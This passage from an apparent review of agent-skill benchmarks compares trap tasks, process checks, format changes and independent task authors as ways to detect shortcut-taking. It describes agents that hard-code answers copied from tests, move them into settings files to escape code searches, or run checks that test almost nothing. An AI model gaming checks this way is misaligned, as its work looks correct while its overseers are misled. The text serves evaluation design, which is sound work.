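| Human-written skills, never revised | 119 | 39.7% |
| Raw records of the learning tasks | 134 | 44.7% |

All four kinds of skill in the table lowered the success rate. The losses range from 8 to 18 successes, and the models all attempted the same 30 tasks. The smaller losses could easily be luck, but the results show no sign that skills helped agents avoid traps. The instructions for writing skills from experience include a warning that future tasks will contain misleading cases and a request for safeguards against them. That general warning doesn't seem to have been enough without an example to learn from.

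An agent can fail one of these tasks without falling for the trap. Without skills, the same models solved 40.1% of the ordinary learning tasks, so the adversarial tasks were no harder overall, and many of the failures may have had ordinary causes. The number of attempts that passed the public tests and then failed the hidden ones would be more informative. Success also varied by type of work. It was highest in data processing, averaging 69.8% across conditions, perhaps because mistakes such as replacing missing values with zero are well known.

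Traps take more work to create than renamed variants because someone has to think of each one. They also catch only the shortcuts that their designer anticipated. None of the traps in the table would reveal an agent that had learned a fixed cell layout or the verifier's tolerances.

### Checking how the agent did the work

Process checks, such as SkillEvolBench's search for hard-coded constants and skipped validation, are meant to detect shortcuts that still produce a correct result. Lei and colleagues give each attempt a process score as well as an outcome score. Their main results combine the two scores, so we can't tell how many shortcuts the process checks caught that hidden tests would have missed.

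Such checks can produce both false positives and false negatives. A tax rate written into a program may be a legitimate constant or an answer copied from a test. An agent can move a copied answer into a settings file, where a search of the program won't find it. Looking for validation in the record can mislead too, because an agent may run a check that tests almost nothing, like the script that looked only for stored results.

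For some tasks, designers can test the finished work on new data. With a spreadsheet, they can change one input, recalculate and check whether the result changes correctly. A number typed in place of a formula will stay the same. This test resembles Helff and colleagues' method of applying one answer to two versions of a puzzle, and designers don't have to judge which constants look suspicious. It won't work for a written report, which has nothing to recalculate.

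### Changing the grading and the author

A designer can test whether a skill depends on the grading format by giving agents two versions of a task with the same data and question. One version asks for the answer in the format used during practice, and the other asks for a new format, such as a short text file instead of cells in a workbook. Both versions must state the format clearly. Running each version with and without the skill shows whether the skill still helps when the format changes, even if one format is harder.

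Some families in SkillTransferBench already vary in this way. Zhu and colleagues change the required precision in a family about checking financial reports, the output format in one about audio signals, and the shape of the finished table in one about spreadsheets. But they change other features at the same time and don't report the effect of the format separately, so there is little evidence for this remedy, although the reasoning behind it is sound. It also requires a second verifier for each task, which could introduce more errors.

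Using an independent author is the broadest remedy, because it can break regularities nobody has noticed. SkillFlow is particularly vulnerable to such regularities, since the same model drafted all of its tasks and verifiers. SkillTransferBench probably has more variety, because Zhu and colleagues drew on six benchmarks by different authors.

Using a different model as the second author would be cheap, but models may share habits, such as always putting headings in the first row. A person who does the job for a living would be better but more expensive. The number of new tasks also matters. With one new task in each of 20 families, and a standard deviation of 50 points in gains across families, the margin of error on the average gain is about 22 points. We could then detect that a 50-point gain had disappeared, but not that an eight-point gain, like the best in SkillFlow, had halved.
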